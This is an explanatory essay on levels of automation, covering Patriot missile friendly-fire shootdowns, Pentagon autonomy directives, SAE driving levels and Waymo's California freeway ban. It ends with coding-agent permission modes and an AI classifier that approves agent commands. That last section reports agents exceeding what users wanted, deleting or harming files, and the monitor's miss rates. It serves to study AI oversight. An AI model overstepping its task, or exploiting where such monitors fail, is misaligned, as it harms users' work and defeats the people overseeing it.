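The inquiry used "autonomous" to mean that the battery lacked its own links to headquarters. Without those links, the crew had little information from other sources, so they depended more on the computer.

It isn't certain which level applied. The Ministry of Defence states that the crew launched the missile, which suggests level 5, but does not name the mode. Hawley blames both shootdowns on the Army's reliance on the automatic mode. The difference probably mattered little. A crew that trusts the computer and has no information against it will approve the launch at level 5 and will raise no objection at level 6. The approval is much like that of software users who accept permission requests out of habit. A delay would have been more useful, since the inquiry found that the computer would probably have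 reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The Army could have known about some of this beforehand. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) reports that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody corrected the fault or taught operators about it. Allied pilots had also learned to fear Patriot's radars, which often locked on to them. Two days after the Tornado was lost, a battery locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, though nobody was hurt.

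### An order to get ready

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The computer could keep tracking and classifying targets, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

About a week later, a battery reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Patriot radars that were close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce false missile trajectories, which Ding calls "ghost tracks". The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers brought to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker to look for the ballistic missile, but it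 found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

With the launchers on standby, the launch decision was at level 5, because the batteries could not fire unless a person acted. Once the launchers were ready, the decision was at level 6, with a target already in the computer. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The commanders had added a consent step, but they had attached it to a control that was also used to get the launchers ready. Consent at level 5 is a safeguard only if the person knows that he or she is giving it.

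An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because it found there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thinks the board was judging in hindsight. He argues that both crews did what the Army had trained them to do, and that the Army had overstated the system's reliability. He counts two shootdowns in 11 engagements during the war, while Ding includes the F-16 and counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements. Either proportion is alarming, though there were too few engagements to give a reliable error rate.

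The Army later added oversight of launch decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But it did not make the training much longer and still moved people to other jobs before they became experts. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

### What fits into a minute

A veto is an independent check only if the operator has time to consult information that the computer did not use. The time left over is

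s = w − (n + c + a)

where w is the time available, n the time to notice and read the alert, c the time to check it, and a the time to decide and act. If s is negative, the operator has to act before the check is complete. In the example below, only the 60 seconds available comes from the Tornado inquiry. The other figures are illustrative.

| Seconds needed | Look at the same display again | Ask headquarters through a radio relay | Look at headquarters' air picture on a data link |
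|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and read the alert | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Check | 10 | 50 | 15 |
| Decide and act | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **25** | **65** | **30** |
| **Left out of 60** | **35** | **−5** | **30** |

The operator has plenty of time to look at the same display, but it mostly repeats the computer's own conclusion. Asking headquarters is a real check, but it takes five seconds longer than the operator has. A working data link would make that check possible without changing the level of automation. If three objects appeared in the same minute, however, one operator would have 20 seconds for each, and even the data link would be too slow.

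If time runs out before the operator responds, a battery at level 5 holds its fire and may let a real missile through, while a battery at level 6 fires and may kill a friendly crew. The better choice depends on which error is more likely and which is worse, and both can change from day to day. Hawley accepts a high level of automation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because operators who try to approve every shot could be overwhelmed.

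In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon, concluded that operators needed more involvement and control. Ding doubts that even experienced operators could have greatly reduced the danger, because they had so little time and information to overrule the computer. He blames the Army and its contractor for developing the software without operators' feedback until it was too late to change the design. Ding's argument is stronger for the Tornado, because more control would have helped the crew that shot it down only if somebody had also loaded the missing codes, connected the battery or narrowed the criteria. The Board's remedy is more convincing for the F/A-18, since clearer control over the launchers could have prevented the shot.

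The problem has since spread beyond missile defence. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI could select military targets faster than people can verify them.

### The advice to abandon levels

Seven years after its Patriot review, the Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to stop using levels of autonomy altogether. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), its task force complained that the armed forces made too little use of proven functions, such as automatic landing and returning to base after losing contact. It thought the levels were one obstacle to wider use.

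The armed services had spent heavily on defining levels and building roadmaps that made each level a milestone for the next generation of machines. The Board believed that most of these roadmaps came from popular versions of Sheridan's work, and that their designers had misread it. Sheridan had provided a vocabulary for describing what the human and the machine were each doing at a given moment, but the roadmaps treated the levels as steps of increasing difficulty and assumed that a vehicle stayed at one level for a whole mission.

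The Board pointed out that one machine may carry out several functions at once, with a person closely involved in some and hardly at all in others. It can therefore be at several levels simultaneously, as SUPERMAN's arm could be at two within a minute. A roadmap also leads engineers to focus on what the computer can do by itself, so they may neglect the displays and controls that let people work with it, and the services then need extra staff to fill the gaps. The Board also thought that a series of levels leading to full autonomy encouraged commanders to fear machines out of control. It argued that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is, because people supervise all of them to some degree.

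This is a strong case against giving a whole vehicle one level. The claim that levels caused brittle designs and wasted money is less well supported, because it rests largely on what the task force saw in the military services. A programme that didn't use levels could neglect its operators just as badly. Patriot's automatic mode came from copying Safeguard into a different setting, and that didn't require a roadmap based on levels.

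In place of levels, the Board proposed examining each design from three views. The first covers the people at each rank, from the operator of one vehicle to the commander of a mission, and which decisions each of them shares with a computer. The second follows the mission through time, since the division of work may change between launch, the main task and the return. The third covers five trade-offs that more automation can upset. Patriot's record in 2003 illustrates all five:

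| Trade-off | How it applied to Patriot |
|---|---|
| Best performance in expected cases, or resilience in unexpected ones | Rules built for fast missile defence coped badly with a descending Tornado. |
| Efficiently following a plan, or noticing that it no longer fits | Firing early left no time for the computer to reclassify the target. |
| Central or distributed decisions | Battalion headquarters controlled the launchers, but the batteries' mode determined what its order did. |
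| A local or a wide view | The battery had its own radar picture but not the picture at headquarters. |
| Short-term or long-term goals | Protecting the battery at once conflicted with keeping allied aircraft safe throughout the war. |

The view by rank would have been especially useful before the F/A-18 was lost, because it covers what the tactical director knows about the batteries below, which a level for each battery would have left out. But the framework has no rule for settling the trade-offs, and it doesn't by itself specify whether silence from an operator means "fire" or "wait". The Board called it a candidate for others to refine. Three years later, the Pentagon's research community on autonomy was still citing it in a briefing, Bornstein (2015), *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*.

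### Human judgment without a ranking

In November 2012, four months after the Board's report, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. In January 2023, the Department of Defense replaced it with a new version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Both versions require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The word "levels" is misleading, because neither version sets a numbered scale or a fixed amount of judgment that every weapon must allow.

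The directive does sort weapons into categories, mainly by whether a weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. By that test, Patriot is semi-autonomous in one mode and autonomous in the other. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that people often confuse the categories, but they are simpler than ten levels. The policy does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, but it requires a much more rigorous review before anyone develops them, as the Board observed in a passage quoted in C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016).

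The 2023 revision added a flowchart for officials and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. It still requires the people who authorise or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and to follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement (Garamone (2023), *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). The 2012 text, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defined an "unintended engagement" as one that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to attack, which fits the F/A-18 case.

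A standard of appropriate judgment can take account of the target, the place and the time available, which a level of automation leaves out. But it can also lose its meaning, as Hawley had seen happen with an older requirement that air-defence weapons stay under "positive human control". Nobody had defined the term clearly, and developers treated the requirement as met if a person was sitting at the console. He concluded that a crew without proper training makes an automated weapon fully automatic in practice, whatever its mode.

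On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that (CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*). The update was due by 3 September. When Tan wrote in late July, it was still pending and the 2023 version remained in force.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on 10 June that would write the requirement for human judgment into law and make it more specific. Its main conditions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), are that operators can supervise a weapon, intervene or end its action, and take manual control if it fails. They must also get adequate monitoring data, and the system must record how it selected its targets. The draft would also set up a register of failures and near misses. Such a register might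 have drawn attention to Patriot's test results before 2003.

These conditions are much easier to inspect than "appropriate" judgment. But Patriot's automatic mode already let operators halt a launch or abort a missile, and the system still shot down the F/A-18. The listed conditions include no minimum time for intervening, so a weapon could have a working stop button that nobody can use in time.

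### Rules for one weapon

Levels can still be useful in some cases, despite the Board's objections. Patriot's two modes share the same radar, computer and missiles, and differ only in how the decision to fire is made. If they are labelled levels 5 and 6, a commander can know exactly what will happen if the crew does nothing. This is close to the purpose the Board thought Sheridan had intended. The Army's original instruction not to use the automatic mode was sound, and was in effect a rule against level 6.

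A level is also a convenient starting point for more detailed rules. A commander might write something like this:

| Computer's classification | Launch decision | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Level 5 | Headquarters confirms that it is hostile. |
| Anti-radiation missile | Level 5 | The track fits a weapon the enemy has, and the crew waits as long as it safely can. |
| Ballistic missile | Level 6 | A distant radar, outside the area of interference, confirms the track. |

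Safety would depend largely on the conditions in the last column. The second rule would have applied to the Tornado, which the computer classified as an anti-radiation missile, and waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. The third would have applied to the launch that destroyed the F/A-18, because the computer was reporting a ballistic missile and had not targeted the aircraft. A distant radar would probably have shown no ballistic missile where the ghost track was, so the computer would not have fired even at level 6.

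The rules also have to specify whose consent is required. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own approval for each engagement. This was still level 5, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a distant headquarters to approve a shot. Hawley thought the change took Patriot out of the fight, although no more ballistic missiles came during the invasion to test the new arrangement.

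## Driverless cars and the six SAE levels

Car makers and regulators also rate automation by number, but their scale takes account of the conditions in which a machine may run by itself. SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, first issued it in January 2014 as a standard called J3016. The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), came out on 20 September 2026. It has six levels, and four questions are enough to tell them apart:

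| SAE level | Who steers and controls the speed? | Who watches the road? | Who takes over if necessary? | Under which conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person | The person | The person | All |
| 1 | The car does one, the person the other | The person | The person | Limited |
| 2 | The car does both | The person | The person | Limited |
| 3 | The car | The car | The person, after an alert or an evident fault | Limited |
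| 4 | The car | The car | The car | Limited |
| 5 | The car | The car | The car | All those in which people can drive |

The levels apply to whichever feature is running, so one car can move between them. It may be at Level 1 with cruise control on, at Level 3 with a traffic jam feature on, and at Level 0 with both off. Rating features separately avoids a mistake that the Defense Science Board found in military roadmaps, which gave a vehicle one level for a whole mission.

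The level also depends on the role the designers gave the person, regardless of what the person does in practice. If a driver ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on, SAE still counts that person as the driver and the feature as Level 1. A carmaker can therefore put a very capable car at Level 2 by requiring the driver to supervise it. In this respect the SAE levels describe permitted autonomy, as Sheridan's do.

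SAE International's 2026 edition describes the levels more plainly than its 2021 edition, which called Level 2 "Partial Driving Automation" and Level 3 "Conditional Driving Automation". Few people could have guessed from those names that the driver must watch the road at Level 2 but not at Level 3. The new description of Level 2 mentions "continual driver supervision", and the one for Level 3 mentions human driving after an alert. SAE warns that these descriptions are not the definitions, which take up much of a 52-page document.

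### The operating domain

The last column of the table refers to the operating domain, which SAE calls the "operational design domain". This is the set of conditions the designers built the feature for, which can include the type of road, the area, the speed, the weather and the time of day. A robotaxi's domain might be all streets in one city with a speed limit up to 45 miles per hour, day or night, except in snow. A regulator can restrict the feature to a narrower domain than the designers intended.

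Levels 4 and 5 differ only in their domains. A shuttle that circles a car park at walking pace is at Level 4, and so is a taxi that crosses a large city at night. A buyer or regulator can learn from the level that no person needs to take over, but must check the domain for almost everything else about what the car can do.

A domain limits a car only if the car can detect when it is about to leave that domain. A car can check its position against a map, but fog or a row of traffic cones may appear without warning. According to a note SAE added in 2021, a passing change such as bad weather or hidden lane markings does not necessarily put the car outside its domain, because the automated system determines when the change is serious enough to require a fallback. If the system underestimates the change, it will keep driving.

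### Why the two scales do not convert

SAE rates a feature that drives for a stretch of time, whereas Sheridan and Verplank rated a single decision. A car makes many kinds of decision on one trip, and their levels on the ten-level list vary widely:

| Decision | SAE level of the feature in use | Level on the ten-level list | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking in an emergency | 0 | 7 | The car brakes without approval, and the driver feels it. |
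| Correcting the steering | 2 | 7 | The car turns the wheel, and the driver sees it move. |
| Changing lane after the driver confirms | 2 | 5 | Silence means no. |
| Changing lane unless the driver cancels | 2 | 6 | Silence means yes. |
| Slowing for traffic while the person reads | 3 | 7 or 8 | The person may have to look at a display to learn the reason. |
| Choosing a lane in a driverless taxi | 4 | 7 or 8 | The passenger has no part in the choice. |
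| Choosing the destination of that taxi | 4 | 1 | The passenger decides. |

SAE Level 2 covers decisions at levels 5, 6 and 7 on the ten-level list, while level 7 appears at four SAE levels. The first row looks the oddest because a car at Level 0 can make one of its most important decisions, to brake in an emergency, without any human approval. SAE excludes automatic emergency braking from its scale because the brake intervenes only for a moment and the driver's job stays the same, which is reasonable for describing who drives the car.

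Each scale also includes something the other omits. Sheridan's upper levels depend on whether the computer reports what it did, a distinction SAE's levels don't make. SAE's levels specify who takes over when the automation can't continue, which Sheridan's ten levels don't. This handover is the main difficulty with Level 3, where a computer may decide everything for twenty minutes and then give the whole job to a person.

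### Asking the person to take over

At Level 3 the person may stop watching the road but must be ready to drive when the car signals a request to take over. SAE International (2016) required the system to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request. The person then drives, and brings the car to a safe stop if that seems necessary. The 2026 description adds an "evident vehicle malfunction" as a reason to respond, so a person who feels a tyre burst is supposed to respond even if no alert sounds.

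If a Level 3 driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, a diagram in ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) shows the car using a "failure mitigation strategy", such as stopping in its lane. At Level 4, the car must bring itself to what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that makes a crash less likely. This difference matters most when the Level 3 driver has already failed to respond, because stopping in the lane can be dangerous on a fast road.

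In a 2019 article, Sheridan and Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, criticised the definition of Level 3 and analysed ways to improve it. The definition's main problem is that it gives the person a duty without ensuring that they can carry it out in the time available.

A person asked to take over from a Level 3 system may have little time. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) detects a closed lane 250 metres ahead and asks the person to take over. The person needs seven seconds to put down a book, look up and understand the situation. If the car keeps its speed, it covers 210 metres in that time, leaving 40 metres for an emergency stop that takes more than 60. At 60 km/h, the car covers about 117 metres in seven seconds, leaving 133 metres for a stop that takes about 20. The figures are illustrative, but they explain why Mercedes-Benz limited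 its first Level 3 system to 60 km/h. The limit made the handover safer by narrowing the operating domain, but the system remained at Level 3.

The car could also brake while it waits for an answer. If it can always stop somewhere safe without help, it meets SAE's main condition for Level 4.

### Where drivers look

Researchers have also tested whether drivers lose track of the road when the car does the driving, mostly at Level 2, where the driver is supposed to keep watching. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies that compared Level 2 with manual driving, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. The differences below are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

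| Outcome | Samples | Level 2 compared with manual driving | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 26 | 0.04 lower | No |
| Looking away from the road | 17 | 0.51 more | Yes |
| Side tasks, all studies | 10 | 0.28 more | Yes |
| Side tasks, simulators only | 3 | 0.76 more | Yes |
| Side tasks, real roads only | 7 | 0.11 more | No |

Drivers with Level 2 automation looked away from the road more, although supervising the car was about as demanding as driving it. The increase in looking away is the most reliable finding, because it held on real roads as well as in simulators and the researchers found no sign that journals had favoured positive results. It does not show how dangerous the glances were. US guidelines treat a single glance of more than two seconds as a distraction, and an average across studies does not show how many glances lasted that long.

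The result for side tasks is weaker, because three simulator samples account for most of it and there were signs of publication bias. But the average may hide a problem that grows with use. In two of the road studies, drivers with Level 2 experience did more side tasks when the automation was on. A manufacturer that tests a system for an hour on new users could easily miss this.

The measures of workload also gave conflicting results. Drivers responded slightly more slowly to test signals at Level 2, which usually indicates a higher workload, but Vasta and Biondi point out that having too little to do can also slow responses. When drivers were given a second task in both conditions, they rated manual driving as clearly more demanding than Level 2 driving (0.58). Without a second task, they rated the two about the same.

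None of this directly measures Level 3. Vasta and Biondi excluded studies of Level 3 alone, partly because they found only one that compared it with manual driving on a real road. An older review by De Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014), *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, comes closer. It examined cars that control both steering and speed and whose drivers need not watch the road all the time. On a scale from 0 to 100, drivers rated their workload at 22.7 in such cars, 38.6 with adaptive cruise control and 43.5 in manual driving. In the automated cars, they also completed 261 percent as many tasks on an in-car screen as in manual driving, compared with 112 percent for adaptive cruise control.

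The large drop in workload seems to conflict with the later finding of no change. However, the 2014 figures come only from drivers' own ratings, and the review's criteria also allowed some systems that would now be Level 2. More usefully, the review found that drivers who had a reason to look for objects around them noticed more than manual drivers did, while drivers busy with something else noticed less. Level 3 allows drivers to be busy with something else but still relies on them in an emergency.

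According to EE World Online, David Kaber suggested a version of Level 3 in which the driver has a larger part in navigating, monitoring the road and the system, and intervening. This would probably keep drivers better informed, but requiring them to monitor the road makes it practically the same as Level 2, where drivers still look away.

Car makers are still pursuing Level 3, which the trade usually calls "eyes-off" driving. General Motors plans to introduce an eyes-off system on an updated 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to Walford (2026), *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*. The system's safety will depend less on its level than on where it is allowed to operate, how early it alerts the driver to take over, and what it does if the driver does not respond.

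### A taxi with nobody at the wheel

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, avoids the handover. Its taxis carry passengers in several US cities with nobody in the driver's seat. They are Level 4 because they drive only in a limited domain and have to reach a safe stop by themselves when they can't continue.

People still help driverless cars from a distance. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) announced new terms for this support, and the standard distinguishes two kinds. In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers and brakes in real time. In remote assistance, the person supplies information or advice while the automated system continues to drive. Waymo described its own arrangement in 2024 as remote assistance. In a confusing situation, the car can send remote staff a question, such as whether a lane is closed. The staff look at its camera views and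 answer, or they propose a path. The car's software decides whether to use the advice and controls the steering and brakes throughout.

The staff therefore influence the route around an obstacle, but braking for a pedestrian is not their job. A Level 4 car must still cope without them if the connection fails. This arrangement doesn't fit anywhere on the ten-level list, because a person offers an option and the computer chooses, the reverse of levels 2 to 4. The car also won't request help if it fails to detect that it needs it.

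Waymo has found in its published safety analyses that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. In a 2018 commentary on Kaber's article, Cummings warned that cars would be "only partially capable, but potentially very dangerous" until they handled uncertainty as well as people in all conditions. Waymo's cars have become much safer than human drivers without meeting that standard, because they don't have to drive in all conditions.

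That record covers only Waymo's cars in Waymo's domain, so another company's Level 4 taxi could do far worse. A crash rate is also an average, so a car with a low rate can still handle a rare situation badly. If a car drives into a closed lane full of road workers and happens to hit nobody, the incident isn't counted as an injury crash.

### California closes the freeways

On 18 May 2026, some of Waymo's driverless cars entered active construction zones, which led to restrictions and corrective measures. In November, three more entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The same week, another Waymo appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles considered these repeated entries an "imminent hazard to public safety" and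 barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. Waymo replied that the incidents on Highway 101 had involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

The DMV did this by adding a freeway restriction to Waymo's two permits, one for its public service and one for its driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The order applied only in California, but Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). It was the second halt to freeway rides in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

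The cars were at Level 4 both before and after the order. On city streets they still steered, watched the road and dealt with their own failures, and no person had a new duty. Only the answer to the fourth question changed, because the allowed domain no longer included freeways. Anyone who tracked only Waymo's SAE level would have missed one of the most serious restrictions a regulator had placed on it.

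The DMV was concerned about construction zones, but it made sense to ban the cars from freeways altogether. A rule against entering construction zones would have relied on the cars to recognise them, which they had just failed to do, whereas a car can identify a freeway from a map. However, the order also keeps the cars off freeways with no construction, where they may drive perfectly well.

Barring the cars from freeways was simpler for the DMV than requiring a person to sit behind the wheel, ready to intervene. That person would have been watching a machine that very rarely needed help, and the evidence from Level 2 gives little reason to expect steady attention. Under the order, Waymo can return to freeways by showing the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action. The measures taken after May did not prevent the November incidents, so the DMV has good reason to ask for evidence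 that the next measures work.

### Why regulators use the scale

Regulators adopted the SAE levels early. The US Department of Transportation used them in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, which Heavy Duty Trucking credits with making J3016 the de facto global standard. SAE had intended the standard to be useful in law, the media and public discussion as well as in engineering (SAE International, 2021). *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for the standard's tenth anniversary, describes how it began as a common vocabulary for the technology and later also covered the roles of people.

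The most useful part of the scale for a regulator is the boundary between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2 a person drives with assistance, while from Level 3 the car drives, at least until it signals for a person to take over. A rule can refer to one side of this boundary without describing particular sensors or software, so it still applies when the technology changes. California, for example, requires autonomous-vehicle permits only for Levels 3 to 5. People who write scales for AI agents have also copied the form of the SAE scale.

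But the boundary depends on the role the maker assigns to the driver, so a more capable car can face lighter rules than a less capable one. A company can avoid the permits by keeping its system at Level 2 and requiring the driver to supervise it, even if the system seldom needs supervision and drivers seldom provide it. A regulator who looks only at the level will have no reason to check whether drivers are supervising.

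The 2026 edition of the SAE levels states that it "is not a safety standard" and is not meant as guidance for safe operation. Governments have begun to set safety requirements separately. In June 2026, members of a United Nations forum approved the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) calls the regulation a major step towards a unified framework. In August, China released a mandatory national standard, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

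## A coding agent and who approves its commands

Unlike a passenger in a driverless taxi, someone using a coding agent can change how much the system does by itself, and may do so several times an hour. A coding agent is an AI agent that reads and edits a software project's files and runs commands on a computer. Those commands can delete files, publish private data or change a live website, so it matters who approves them. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has permission settings that closely match several of Sheridan's ten levels.

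### One session, step by step

Suppose a web shop charges tax twice on some orders, and a programmer asks Claude Code to fix it. The session might go like this:

1. The agent searches the code, finds the fault and writes a plan: correct the tax calculation, add a test, and repair the wrong totals in the shop's database.
2. The programmer deletes the database repair from the plan and approves the rest.
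3. The agent edits two files.
4. It runs the tests, and one fails.
5. It stops to ask whether to round the tax on each item or on the whole order. The programmer chooses the whole order.
6. It finishes the edit, runs the tests again and sends the change to the project's shared repository.
7. It starts to put the new version on the live website.

Plan approval is at level 5, because the agent recommends a course of action and carries it out only if the user agrees. According to Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*, the agent can normally explore during planning but cannot edit the code until the user approves the plan. The user can rewrite the plan, send the agent back to improve it, or approve it. When approving it, the user chooses either to approve each edit or to have the edits checked another way, normally by a second AI model. With a single keystroke, the user therefore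 approves the plan and sets the level for the steps that follow, a choice that has no row in the 1978 table.

The question in step 5 falls between two rows. The agent narrows the options to two, as at level 3, but then carries out the programmer's choice itself, whereas at level 3 the person has to act.

The levels of the edits and commands depend on the mode:

| Mode | What the agent may do without asking | Level |
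|---|---|---|
| Plan | Read files and explore | 5 for the plan |
| Manual | Read files and run commands that change nothing | 5 for edits and most other commands |
| Accept edits | Also edit files in the project folder | 7 for those edits, 5 for most other commands |
| Auto | Routine actions, and whatever a second model approves | 7 |
| Don't ask | Only what the settings or the user's own rules already allow | 7 for those actions, no level for the rest |
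| Bypass permissions | Almost anything | 7 |

Level 7 fits when the programmer is watching the actions appear on the screen. Level 8 is closer when the programmer is away and must scroll back later to find out what happened. The "don't ask" mode suits runs with nobody present because it refuses any action that would otherwise need an approval prompt. A refused action has no level because the scale doesn't cover actions the computer may never take.

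### A second model as the approver

Anthropic released auto mode as a preview on 24 March 2026 and opened it to all Claude Code users on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team subscriptions. Recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use special settings for health data.

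Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it handles an action:

1. If the action only reads something, or a narrow rule of the user's already allows it, the action goes ahead.
2. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the programmer can review and undo them later.
3. A second model, the classifier, reviews almost everything else, including most shell commands and web requests. Its first pass gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If that pass flags the action, a slower pass reasons about it and decides.
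4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent gets a reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the approval prompts return.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get an action approved. In the web shop session, the classifier would normally let the agent send the change to the shared repository, but it would block the release to the live website unless the programmer had specifically asked for it.

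The scale has no row for this arrangement. One model proposes and the other must consent, as at level 5, but every row of the scale has a person in the second role. If a rater treats the two models as one computer, the session is at level 7, because that computer acts without the person's approval and the person can see what it did. Bypass mode is also at level 7, so a session gets the same rating whether a second model checks the risky commands or nothing does.

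The classifier can also keep blocking an action after the user approves it. The approval counts only if it names the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. Even then, some blocks stay in place unless the user leaves auto mode. Sheridan's scale has the computer disregard the person only at level 10, where it acts regardless of what the person wants, whereas here it declines to act when the person has told it to.

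In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. The classifier blocked 0.4 percent of the ordinary actions and missed about nine of the 52 cases (17 percent). The first pass alone would have missed fewer, but it would have blocked 8.5 percent of the ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as approval. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

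Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who had been checking every action carefully. Whether auto mode makes a session safer therefore depends on how carefully the user was checking before.

### Ninety-seven yeses in a hundred

Users accept 97 percent of Claude Code's approval prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who answer many prompts stop paying attention to them.

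The 97 percent approval rate alone doesn't prove this. Most commands are harmless, and if 97 percent of them were, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent. The comparison with plans is stronger evidence but imperfect, because users often reject a plan just to get a better one, while a user who rejects a command is more likely to be stopping something.

Plans are also easier to judge than single commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares what users see when agents ask for approval. Plans and previews of file changes give the most information, but most prompts show only a raw command on a single line. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could do almost anything.

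Plans also concern the decisions that users still make themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Approving a command is a decision of the second kind, which users mostly leave to the agent. That is a good reason for people to put their effort into the plan, although a plan can't list every command in advance. The web shop plan, for example, includes "add a test" but not any software the agent might install to run it.

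By June 2026, 62 percent of users had already avoided prompts by using bypass mode or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. For these users, auto mode added checks where there had been few or none.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than trust. A tool that learns from a user's clicks could therefore infer that the user wants fewer prompts when the user is only in a hurry. The study also points out that an agent can stay within its permissions and still exceed its task. In accept-edits mode, the agent could rewrite ten files that have nothing to do with tax without triggering a prompt.

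*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt had not made clear what the command would do. These counts show that both problems cause losses, but not which is riskier, since nobody reports the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

### The study of 1,053 testers

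To compare people with the classifier directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study, knowing they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

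The testers stopped 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89 percent. Anthropic's totals also show how often the two agreed:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the testers and the classifier, the classifier would have caught 937 dangerous commands and the testers only six more. To catch those six, the testers would have had to answer every prompt. Both missed another 110, about one in ten of the dangerous commands.

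The 89 percent means little without a false alarm rate, because a check that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053. The best available figure for that rate is the 0.4 percent from the March test, which used an earlier version of the classifier. Together, the two results suggest that the check stops most of the clearly dangerous commands and rarely blocks harmless ones.

People also stopped fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. That could explain part of the drop, though the drop is large enough that fatigue is a likely cause.

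If the drop does come from fatigue, asking about fewer commands could make people better at stopping the dangerous ones. Suppose a filter forwards so few commands that the person keeps catching 17 percent of the dangerous ones they see. If the filter forwards a share q of all dangerous commands, the person catches 0.17q of the total. That beats the 5 percent of a tired person who sees everything whenever

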